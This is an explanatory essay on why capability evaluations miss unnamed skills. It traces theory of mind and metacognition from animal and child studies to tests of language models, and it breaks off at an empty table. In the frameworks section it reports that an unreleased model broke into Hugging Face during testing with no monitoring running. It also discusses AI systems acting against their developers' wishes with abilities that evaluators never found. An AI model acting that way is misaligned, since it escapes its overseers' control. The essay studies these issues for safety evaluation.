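# How capability evaluations miss skills that nobody has named yet

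## What a capability evaluation measures, and how a skill can escape it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Companies that build large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and independent assessors run them too. The set of tests an assessor runs on a model is called an evaluation suite.

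Somebody has to think of each test, so a suite covers the abilities its designers had in mind. But an ability can exist long before it has a name. People have always guessed at one another's beliefs and monitored their own thinking, yet psychologists coined the terms "theory of mind" and "metacognition" for these abilities only in the 1970s. An AI model may likewise have an unnamed skill, meaning an ability that its evaluators have no concept of and therefore no test for.

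### From a score to an ability

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic. She writes 200 word problems with known answers and gives the model each one in a prompt, along with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. A program then compares the model's final number with the right one. If 150 match, the score is 75%. Evaluators score other tasks differently, such as by running the model's code or asking experts to grade an essay, but the procedure is much the same.

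Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, puts this in general form. A task $M$ is a set of instances $\mu$, here the single word problems. A system $\pi$ gives a response to each, which the evaluator turns into a number $R(\pi,\mu)$. Since a model may answer differently on different runs, its performance on an instance is the expected value $\psi(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$. The usual benchmark score is an average of estimated performance over the $N$ instances that somebody happened to collect:

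$$\text{score}=\frac{\hat{\psi}(\pi,\mu_1)+\hat{\psi}(\pi,\mu_2)+\dots+\hat{\psi}(\pi,\mu_N)}{N}$$

The score supports a forecast about further questions from the same pool. Concluding that "this model can do arithmetic" requires a further inference, because the formula has no term for ability. Burden distinguishes performance, which belongs to a model and a test together, from capability, a hidden property of the model that causes it to do well or badly. If the test is a set of mazes, performance is the percentage solved. A capability might be the size of the largest maze the model solves reliably, which should stay the same when hard mazes replace the easy ones. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

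Psychologists have worried about this step for much longer. They use the word "construct" for a property, such as working memory, that they infer from behaviour and cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several checks for construct validity, including whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the property, and whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar properties but not on tests of different ones.

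Burden gives the example of a benchmark that asks a model to sort movie reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A system could identify the film, look up its average rating online and answer accordingly. It might score quite well without being able to read the tone of a review. Tests can also underestimate an ability. A dog scores zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read.

To avoid the dog's problem, an evaluator has to get the subject to show what it can do. For AI models this is called elicitation, and it is done with prompts, tools or extra training. It can greatly affect the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory). Another team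 then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

Elicitation is even harder with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. A base model continues whatever document it receives. If it receives a question, it may write a second question, as if continuing an exam paper, even though it could have produced the answer. The evaluator must therefore write a text whose natural continuation would display the ability, which is difficult if she hasn't thought of that ability.

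### Four situations

Whether an evaluation suite detects a skill depends on whether anyone has a concept of that skill and whether anyone has gotten the model to show it.

A skill may be named and tested, and hacking is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reports that with the right tools the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI had already named this danger and was looking for it.

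A skill may also be named but untested, or tested by one company and not by another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations, among four categories of severe risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. Google does assess its models for harmful manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a chapter to it.

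Some skills show in a model's behaviour before anyone has named them. Early users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, noticed that it did better at sums when it wrote out its working. Researchers did not yet have a term for the technique.

Finally, a skill may have no name, and no model may ever have displayed it. No one can give a real example, because doing so would name the skill. Barnett and Thiergart suggest a candidate, which is that a language model also trained on genomes might spot biological threats that humans miss. An evaluator unaware of such threats would not know what to ask for.

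The problem of unnamed skills arises in these last two situations, which call for different remedies. If the skill already appears in the transcripts, an observant reader may be enough. If nobody has drawn it out, something must first make the model use it, whether by accident or by deliberate search. The buffer overflows were a different and more tractable problem, because the evaluators knew what they were looking for and had not tried hard enough.

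### How "not shown" becomes "cannot"

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. In AI, safety cases are still more a goal than a practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". But AI developers already publish looser arguments of the same kind, and these rely heavily on capability evaluations.

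Barnett and Thiergart note that such arguments often assume a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not demonstrate in tests. Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), describes the procedure behind this assumption. Assessors list the ways a system could do harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If the model succeeds, they hold back the release or stop training until they have dealt with the risk. If it fails, they take it to be safe to deploy.

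That last step assumes at least that the list of harms is complete, that failure at the proxy implies failure at the real task, and that the assessors drew out the model's best performance. An unnamed skill undermines the first assumption, and the results can't reveal this because no proxy task tests for the skill.

A little probability shows how much this matters. Write $S$ for "the model has the skill" and $N$ for "the suite shows no sign of it". Bayes' rule gives

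$$\frac{P(S\mid N)}{P(\neg S\mid N)}=\frac{P(N\mid S)}{P(N\mid \neg S)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a model has a skill, and that tests never detect the skill in a model that lacks it. If a test that catches the skill nine times in ten when it is present finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If elicitation is so poor that the test catches the skill only one time in twenty, the same result lowers the probability to about 49%. If no test in the suite is relevant to the skill, the probability stays at 50%, no matter how many other tests the assessor runs.

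Burden makes a related point about red teams, people who attack a model to find its faults. When a red team finds nothing, he quotes Carl Sagan: "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." If the search would probably have found a fault, finding nothing is some evidence that the fault is absent. The quote is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it does hold for a skill that no test touches.

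How bad this is depends on who might use the skill. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do. That is hard, but it gives evaluators a standard to meet. If the worry is a system acting on its own against its developers' wishes, the system might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered. Extra training cannot reliably reveal these abilities beforehand, because the trainers would need examples of the skill. They conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, at least while evaluators rely only on observed behaviour.

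### Where the frameworks stand in 2026

Much of this argument still applies to the documents in which developers set out their safety procedures. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets capability thresholds in four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine-learning research together with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend

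If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google deems its risk acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is Barnett and Thiergart's premise almost word for word. Google says it keeps looking for further domains and draws on what it learns after release, so its list of domains can grow, but the decision about a given model depends on the list at the time.

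OpenAI has gone further on elicitation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. This is a sensible answer to the buffer-overflow problem within the categories OpenAI tracks, but it doesn't help with a skill that falls outside them.

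The categories themselves change. In 2023 OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, and had a separate process for identifying "unknown unknowns". The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a further rewrite in August, after an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI had no monitoring running on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach suggests that estimates can be badly wrong even for a closely watched ability like hacking, which was already a named danger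 with its own tests.

Anthropic, another leading developer, at least puts the assumption in writing. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient", and the stated limitations include the chance that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Barnett and Thiergart had asked for this kind of disclosure in 2024, along with review by outside experts. Another part of the report, on AI systems that automate AI research, has now had such a review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The question remained open even though METR had extensive access to private data and the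 ability already had a name and a threshold.

### Perhaps only a new mixture

A sceptic may doubt that unnamed skills matter much, since most could be general abilities applied to new tasks. Language models can combine tasks without limit, and Burden gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. This ability has no name and does not need one, because a model that is good at algebra, Latin and verse will probably manage it. He similarly argues that writing malware, one of the "dangerous capabilities" in safety frameworks, is less a capability than general programming ability applied to a dangerous task. If most unnamed skills are like this, evaluators need good measures of a modest number of general abilities rather than a longer list of tests, and can predict the rest from those measures.

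This is a serious position. In terms of the odds above, it means that tests of component skills would be evidence about their combination, even if nobody had ever thought of that combination. For example, a model that fails at algebra will fail at algebra in Latin verse. Whether the position holds for a given skill is an empirical question, and a statistical test can check whether a newly named skill adds predictive power beyond the skills already named. The view is also a check on enthusiasm, since it is easy to coin a word for some pattern in a model's output and then treat the word as a discovery.

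The sceptic's argument is much less reassuring about a model that scores well on every component skill. High scores make it more likely that the model also has the combined skill, but someone still has to think of that combination before asking whether it is dangerous. Partial scores are also hard to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with some competence at several component skills might pick up the missing pieces from material in its prompt, and that it is difficult to predict when this will happen. The sceptic may well be right about what an unnamed skill is, but the list of threats would still be incomplete.

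### Four dates

Four dates let us compare cases as different as a child's grasp of other minds and a language model's arithmetic: when the skill was first present, first reported, first named, and first tested with controls against easier explanations. The date of first presence is usually the vaguest. For human abilities it may lie in prehistory, but for a model it can be no later than the end of training. If the developer has kept the model, researchers can also give it tests devised years later.

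The dates need not come in that order. The dangers in safety frameworks are usually named before a model has the ability. For example, OpenAI was tracking cybersecurity in 2023, with "critical" as the highest grade of risk, and first assigned that grade to a model in 2026. With an unnamed skill, the ability comes first, and the questions are how long it took to be named and what prompted the naming. Theory of mind was not named until 1978.

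## Theory of mind, named in 1978

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of a chimpanzee. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as wanting, knowing or pretending, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because assuming they exist makes it possible to predict behaviour. As far as they knew, every human adult attributes mental states in this way, and they wanted to find out whether a chimpanzee does too.

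### Sarah and the photographs

In the 1910s Wolfgang Köhler had hung fruit out of reach of his apes and watched them work out how to get it. Premack and Woodruff instead showed their chimpanzee, Sarah, a person with a problem. Sarah was fourteen, had learned a simple visual language when she was young, and had watched a lot of television.

They made four thirty-second films of a man in a cage trying to get some bananas. In one film, the bananas hung from the ceiling. In the others, they lay too far outside the bars, outside with a box blocking his way, or behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer showed Sarah a film, froze the last few seconds, gave her two photographs and left the room so he could not give away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell to call the trainer back.

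Sarah, the chimpanzee, was right on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes were on the problem of moving a box loaded with cement blocks, which most of Köhler's apes had also failed to solve. Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as a chimpanzee doesn't see why anyone would unload a box before pushing it.

She could not have been matching objects in the photograph to objects in the film, because the same objects appeared in every scene. She also did well with less familiar problems. She picked a key when a man was locked in a cage, and a burning paper wick when a man was shivering beside a dead heater. When she had to choose between intact, twisted and broken keys, or between similar versions of the other objects, she made one error in eight choices, according to the paper's errata.

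To check whether Sarah was just choosing what she would do herself, Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems with two actors: Keith, her favourite trainer, and "Bill", whom she did not much like. This time the photographs showed either a good outcome or a bad one, such as the man falling over the box. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. If she had only been imagining herself in the cage, the actor should have made no difference. But she might just have enjoyed seeing Bill fall over, and Premack and Woodruff needed two more rounds of testing to show that both the film and the photographs affected her choice.

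None of this shows that Sarah thought about what anyone knew or believed. In one experiment that tried to test this, Premack and Woodruff filmed a woman and a four-year-old girl attempting the same six tasks, to see whether Sarah expected the girl to do worse. Sarah picked the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. The experimenters then remembered that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so the result was uninformative. They acknowledged that their experiments defended the thesis "more in principle than in fact".

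### The objection, and a better test

The journal printed the paper with replies from other researchers. In one of them, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978) asked why Sarah could not have predicted the man's behaviour from behaviour alone. She had spent years watching people fetch things and light heaters. He thought crediting her with beliefs about beliefs was justified only if reaching her answer from behaviour alone would have been far more complicated, and he couldn't tell whether it would have been.

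Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, made a similar objection. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains it with an example in which somebody is looking for food and there is chocolate in a basket. An onlooker who knows where the chocolate is may predict, without considering what the person believes, that the person will look in the basket.

An onlooker who reasons about minds predicts that searchers will look where they believe an object is, while one who considers only the state of the world predicts that they will look where it really is. When the searcher is right, the two predictions agree, so the onlookers can't be told apart however many correct answers they give. A test can distinguish them only if the searcher is wrong. Bennett suggested ways to arrange this, such as letting Sarah see someone turn a key while the man was not looking.

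Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test of this kind for children in 1983. In its best-known version a boy called Maxi puts away some chocolate and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is gone. The child has to point to where Maxi will look when he comes back. The abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an online entry on the trait, gives the proportion of children who answered correctly for both of two such stories:

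| Age | Correct on both stories |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0% |
| 4–6 | 57% |
| 6–9 | 86% |

Forgetting explains few of the mistakes. When children aged four to six got the answer wrong, they had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases.

A child might still pass by following a rule of thumb that people look for things where they left them. Wimmer and Perner made this less likely by continuing their stories with a question the rule doesn't answer, which was where the boy would tell someone else to look. If he wants to mislead a rival, his lie will send the rival to the object's real location, because he is himself mistaken about where it is. Of the children who had answered the first question correctly, 85% also worked out where he would send a rival and where he would send a friend.

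Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the test and gave it to three groups. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The experimenter also asks two questions to check that the child knows where the marble is now and remembers where it was at first.

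Every child answered both of those questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed on both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. The autistic children had the highest average mental age of the three groups, so general ability does not explain the difference. On the second trial, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, and the children who failed pointed there, answering with $w$.

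So the name came five years before a published test that could separate reasoning about beliefs from reasoning about the world. It is unclear whether the name led to the test. Bloom and German describe Wimmer and Perner as building on the replies to Premack and Woodruff. Perner remembered it a little differently in an oral history interview for the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD, 2008). He said Wimmer had been studying how children understand stories and had noticed that tales like *Hänsel and Gretel* depend on deception, which involves creating a false belief. The two men were already about to run a false-belief study when they heard about the 1978 paper and the philosophers' suggestion. Perner said the suggestion made their test more elegant.

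### What was missing before 1978

English already had words for mental states, and Premack and Woodruff drew their examples from ordinary sentences, such as one about a man who believes in ghosts and another about somebody who is only pretending. Psychologists had also worked on the subject before. In 1920 Edward Thorndike proposed a "social intelligence", the ability to understand and manage other people. Jean Piaget studied how young children fail to take another point of view, which he called egocentrism. In his best-known test, a child looks at a model of three mountains and has to say what someone sitting elsewhere would see. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science names Piaget's work of 1929 and the 1978 paper as the two works that sparked developmental psychologists' interest in the field.

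These earlier ideas gave psychologists no way to test whether an individual could represent somebody else's belief as a belief, separately from whether it was true. Thorndike's social intelligence was too broad for this, since a person might manage others well for many reasons. Piaget's mountain problem was too narrow because a child can solve it with spatial skill, by working out lines of sight. Baron-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Peter Hobson in which autistic children did as well on such visual tasks as their mental age would predict. A psychologist with only Piaget's tests would have concluded that these children could take another person's perspective. But most of the autistic children in the Sally and Anne study, published a year later, could not say where Sally would look.

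A test with a sensible name missed a large difference between groups of children. This part of the case applies best to AI.

The rest of the analogy is weaker, because it was already common knowledge in 1977 that people think about what other people think. Of the four situations described earlier, theory of mind was closer to a named but untested skill than to a skill nobody had noticed. An evaluator who listed the things people say about one another would have included "knows what others believe". An AI skill with no counterpart in human life would not be on any such list, so we can't infer much from this case about how long that kind of skill might go unrecognised.

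The case of theory of mind suggests one reason a familiar ability can escape study. Premack and Woodruff remarked that readers would find it so natural to see the man in the film as *wanting* the bananas that they might wonder who could see it any other way. An ability that every adult has and nobody teaches doesn't attract much attention. Psychologists began to examine this one closely when they asked about subjects who might lack it, first a chimpanzee and then young or autistic children.

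### One label, several abilities

Later researchers doubted that the name refers to a single thing. Bloom and German argued that the false-belief test requires abilities other than theory of mind and also leaves out parts of theory of mind. To pass, a child has to follow a story with two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Three-year-olds also fail similar puzzles that involve no beliefs. In one, the experimenter photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In another, the child has to ignore a marble in plain view and say where a different marble is behind a screen. Older autistic children pass both puzzles but still fail the false-belief test, so their difficulty does seem to be with belief, but the same can't be inferred for three-year-olds.

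Children who fail the test can still do a good deal of mind-reading. Bloom and German describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw a toy go onto a high shelf and later asked a parent for it. The children named the toy and pointed to it more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy note that well before the age of four, infants in looking-time experiments stare longer when somebody acts against his or her own false belief. Psychologists still disagree about whether infants understand false beliefs or the two methods measure different abilities.

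Research on apes supports the same conclusion. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, found that twenty years of this research had brought no substantial progress. Call and Tomasello (2008) were more positive, but only after splitting the question into parts. They judged that there was solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. Some evidence of that came in 2016, when Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and found that the animals looked towards the place where a person would wrongly expect to find something.

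The name "theory of mind" may have held research back here. Thirty-five years after Premack and Woodruff introduced it, Zawidzki (2013) complained in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"* that most researchers could describe such results only as a full theory of mind or as mere generalisation from behaviour. There was no accepted name for anything in between.

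### The test reaches language models

Theory of mind had been a named concept for decades by the time language models could answer questions about Sally and Anne, and some AI test plans now include social cognition as a category. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported the first widely discussed results in 2023 and published a fuller version in 2024. As *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) recounts, he compared eleven models on two kinds of task. One was the familiar story in which someone moves an object. In the other, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the character thinks is inside. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-old children.

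A model's training data may include hundreds of papers about Sally and Anne, so it might give the right answer without working anything out. To try to prevent this, Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks by hand, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). New tasks stop a model from reciting a memorised story, but it could still recognise the kind of story and give the usual answer.

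Tomer Ullman tested for this in 2023 by making small changes to the tasks. In one version the popcorn bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and the wrong label doesn't give her a false belief. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed many of the original tasks but answered incorrectly when changes like this one altered the correct answer. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reprints a similar pair of tasks from a study by Shapira and colleagues. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie will look in box A if she is out of the room during the move. It got the
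answer wrong when she stays in the room, where she sees the move and so will look in box B.

These mistakes are the opposite of a young child's. A three-year-old answers with $w$, the real location, when Sally's belief is false, whereas the models answered as if a belief were false even when $b$ and $w$ were the same. Baron-Cohen and colleagues' control questions would not have caught this, because they check only whether the child knows the facts. The test had no version in which Sally watched the marble move, and there was little reason to include one for children. A test's controls rule out the shortcuts its designers expect from their usual subjects, and a language model may use others.

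Bloom and German thought that we might learn little from a child or an animal failing the false-belief test, but that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. For a language model, a pass on the standard version is weak evidence of theory of mind, since the model has probably read the test. A pass on altered versions it has not seen is much stronger evidence.

Ullman's examples don't settle the question for GPT-4, which was stronger than the model that failed them. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a broad set of existing tests. It did about as well as people on false beliefs and sometimes better on other tasks, such as understanding irony. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that the older tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. This is a fair worry about the scores, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 relied on memory.

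Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether language models have theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* reviews a range of successes, some well beyond false-belief tasks, and cautiously concludes that models can succeed on tests designed for humans. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) states the opposing view in its title. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026) compares humans and models again, but calls the ability mentalization. Some of the disagreement is about what "theory of mind" means. A model could predict what people will do in most situations without representing beliefs as people do, and whether that counts as theory of mind depends on which of the abilities under the label one cares about. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also several generations old, so their failures are poor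 evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### The four dates

Humans first had theory of mind at some unknown date in prehistory. The first report of it is almost as hard to date, since any old story about a trick is a report of sorts. The name dates from 1978 and the first properly controlled test from 1983. Those five years are short compared with the millennia before the skill was named, though everyday language already described much of it during that time.

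Language models, by contrast, came after both the name and the test. Kosinski's report dates from 2023, so if GPT-4 had the ability at all, it had it by then. Only the date of the first proper test is still in dispute, because a test that was adequate for four-year-olds needed new controls for language models. Because the ability already had a name, researchers knew what to look for, but the standard test and its answers were also in the text the models learned from.

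## Metacognition, named in the 1970s

Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the control that this knowledge makes possible. A student uses it when she decides she has revised enough, or skips an exam question because she doubts she can answer it. Unlike with theory of mind, psychologists were testing parts of this ability before they had a word for the whole.

### From a feeling to a field

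Most people have failed to recall a name yet felt sure they would recognise it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether that feeling is accurate. When participants could not recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognise it and then tried to. The predictions were fairly accurate in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. An ordinary memory test would have given all of those unrecalled answers a score of zero.

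The feeling may come from noticing how much else comes to mind, such as the first letter of the name, rather than from looking directly into memory. These fragments are usually right.

The psychologist John Flavell came to metacognition by studying children. In *Developmental changes in memorization processes*, Flavell, Friedrichs and Hoyt (1970) gave children from nursery school to fourth grade a set of items and unlimited time to study them, until they could recall them all in order. The older children tended to name the items to themselves and then test themselves. They were also better at predicting how many items they could remember. According to Flavell's later summary, the older children were usually right when they said they were ready, and the younger ones were usually wrong.

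Flavell introduced the word "metamemory" in 1971 for what people know about their own memory, and by 1976 he was using the broader "metacognition". His 1979 article in *American Psychologist* is the usual citation, but it mostly organised a field that already existed. The article covered lasting beliefs, such as a child's belief that she is better at arithmetic than at spelling, and passing experiences, such as the sudden sense of not having understood something. In *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation* (1977), Brown and DeLoache already pointed to several reviews of how metacognition develops, and listed its basic skills as predicting the result of an action, checking whether it worked, monitoring progress and asking whether something makes sense.

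Also in 1977, Ellen Markman asked young schoolchildren to help her judge whether some instructions were clear. One set was for a card game in which players turn over their cards and look for the "special card", but she never said what made a card special, so nobody could have played it. Many of the youngest children noticed no problem until they tried to carry out the instructions.

In a follow-up, *Realizing that you don't understand* (1979), Markman gave older children short essays that contradicted themselves. In one, fish live where it is too dark to see colours, yet recognise their food by its colour. Children often missed the contradictions, even though they could recall the information and draw the inferences, and were generally willing to question the experimenter. Markman concluded that children in third to sixth grade are capable of processes that they do not carry out spontaneously.

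These children had the component skills but did not combine them unprompted, which is a problem for the sceptic who hopes to predict combined skills from their components.

Brown and DeLoache warned against reading too much into such failures. They called children "universal novices" and wrote that an adult learning chess has many of the same difficulties. They also cited a study in which an expert solving physics problems showed less self-questioning than a relative beginner, because much of the work had become automatic. A test that counted visible self-checking would therefore have ranked the expert lower.

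### What an answer sheet leaves out

According to Brown and DeLoache, psychologists before the 1960s mostly found that older children remembered more than younger ones and explained this by a larger memory "capacity", which only restated the result. Later experimenters improved on this by recording whether a child used a memory strategy such as rehearsal, but they learned little about the children who did not. Brown and DeLoache wrote of those children that "we have no way of knowing what it is that they are doing".

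They preferred experiments in which the mistakes were informative. Robert Siegler, for example, had children predict which way a balance scale would tip. Some considered only the number of weights on each side, while others also considered distance from the centre when the numbers were equal. Siegler chose problems on which these rules gave different answers, so that a child's errors showed which rule the child used.

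Measuring metacognition also requires recording how sure the person was of each answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each take a 100-question test and mark every answer "sure" or "unsure".

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 63 | 49 |
| Right and unsure | 7 | 21 |
| Wrong and sure | 7 | 21 |
| Wrong and unsure | 23 | 9 |

Both get 70 right, and both say "sure" 70 times. Neither the score nor the overall level of confidence separates them. To see the difference, take the share of right answers that each was sure of and subtract the share of wrong answers that each was sure of:

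$$\text{Ana: } \frac{63}{70}-\frac{7}{30}\approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{49}{70}-\frac{21}{30}=0$$

We can't use Ben's confidence to decide which of his answers to trust. Among the answers marked "sure", Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben is still right 70%. An examiner who recorded only right and wrong would have rated them equally good.

Psychologists call this property metacognitive sensitivity. It differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If Ben had said "70% sure" about every question, his calibration would have been perfect, but his sensitivity would still have been zero.

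In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) gives an example in which calibration favours the model that is worse at recognising its own errors. Model A is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, but it is 95% confident when right and 60% confident when wrong. A has the better calibration score, but only B's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

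### The measures in use today

Most tests allow more than two levels of confidence. One common measure, the type-2 AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer was given with more confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. Ana scores about 0.83 and Ben 0.5.

Comparing people of different ability this way is not quite fair, because metacognitive sensitivity depends heavily on how well someone does the task itself (*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, 2026). A person who is guessing has little evidence for judging her guesses.

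Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, offers a correction. Suppose people have to say whether each word in a series was on a list they studied. Let $H$ be the proportion of listed words to which they say yes, and $F$ the proportion of unlisted words to which they say yes. Their sensitivity is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With $H=84\%$ and $F=16\%$, $d'$ is about 2.

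Researchers then calculate meta-$d'$, which is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses it to compare confidence scales for language models because it is meant to be independent of response bias, such as a habit of giving high ratings. Since meta-$d'$ and $d'$ have the same units, researchers can divide meta-$d'$ by $d'$. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1, the ratio is 0.5, which means the person's confidence ratings reflect only about half of the available sensitivity.

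This ratio works for two-choice tasks. Cacioli had applied it to open-ended trivia questions, where there is no yes-or-no decision from which to calculate $d'$, and later withdrew the result because the calculation forced the ratio close to 1. The replacement measures how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

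Here $H(\text{correct})$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct before one sees the confidence rating, and $I$ is the part that the rating removes. This $H$ is unrelated to the proportion above. Ana's ratings remove 0.32 of the initial 0.88 bits, or about 36%, while Ben's remove none.

### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every candidate token. These probabilities provide a measure of the model's confidence without a separate question, but a program that marks only the final answer discards them.

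In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities that large models assigned to the options were well calibrated. The researchers also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. In addition, they trained models to estimate in advance whether they would answer correctly. Both kinds of estimate were useful, though the trained ones were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

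More recent results depend on how researchers obtain the confidence rating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that token probabilities, numerical ratings and confidence stated in words do not measure the same thing, and that models are mostly overconfident when they put their confidence into words.

The clearest comparison is in *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 54 open-weight models (models whose developers have published the parameters) the same two-choice general-knowledge questions, in French, that 181 people had answered in an earlier study. The models were right 66% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 86%, while the people were right 72% of the time, with an average of 79%. Type-2 AUROC was 0.57 for the models and 0.71 for the people.

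Hou and colleagues then reran 51 of the models and recorded the token probabilities of the two options. In the 41 models that gave enough usable data, the probabilities scored 0.76, slightly above the human figure, while the same models' stated confidence scored 0.57. The researchers chose the cut-off for usable data after seeing the results, but the probabilities still scored 0.71 with a looser cut-off that included 48 models. These models had information about which answers were right that their stated ratings mostly did not reflect. An evaluator who only asked the models how sure they were would have underestimated how much of this information they had.

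The gap may also be smaller in larger models. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, stated confidence scored only 0.03 below the human figure, although the uncertainty is large with so few models. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so their averages are a poor guide to the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

A second task shows how easily a test of metacognition can measure something else. The models learned an artificial grammar from examples, classified new strings of letters and placed a low or high wager on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same wager. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, always wagered low, though it was right 87% of the time. The wagers mostly reflected a preference for a label, so they don't show that these models couldn't tell when they were right. When Hou and colleagues labelled the wagers A and B and then swapped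 the labels, 30 of the 51 models they reran chose the same letter at least 90% of the time.

Number scales also have problems. Cacioli cites a 2026 finding by Dai that more than 78% of models' ratings on a 0-to-100 scale fell on just three round numbers.

Cacioli therefore used token probabilities, averaged over each answer. Four small open-weight models each answered 8,000 trivia questions at seven randomness settings, for a total of 224,000 trials. The results below are for the larger set of questions at the standard setting.

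| Model | Answers right | Uncertainty removed by confidence |
|---|---|---|
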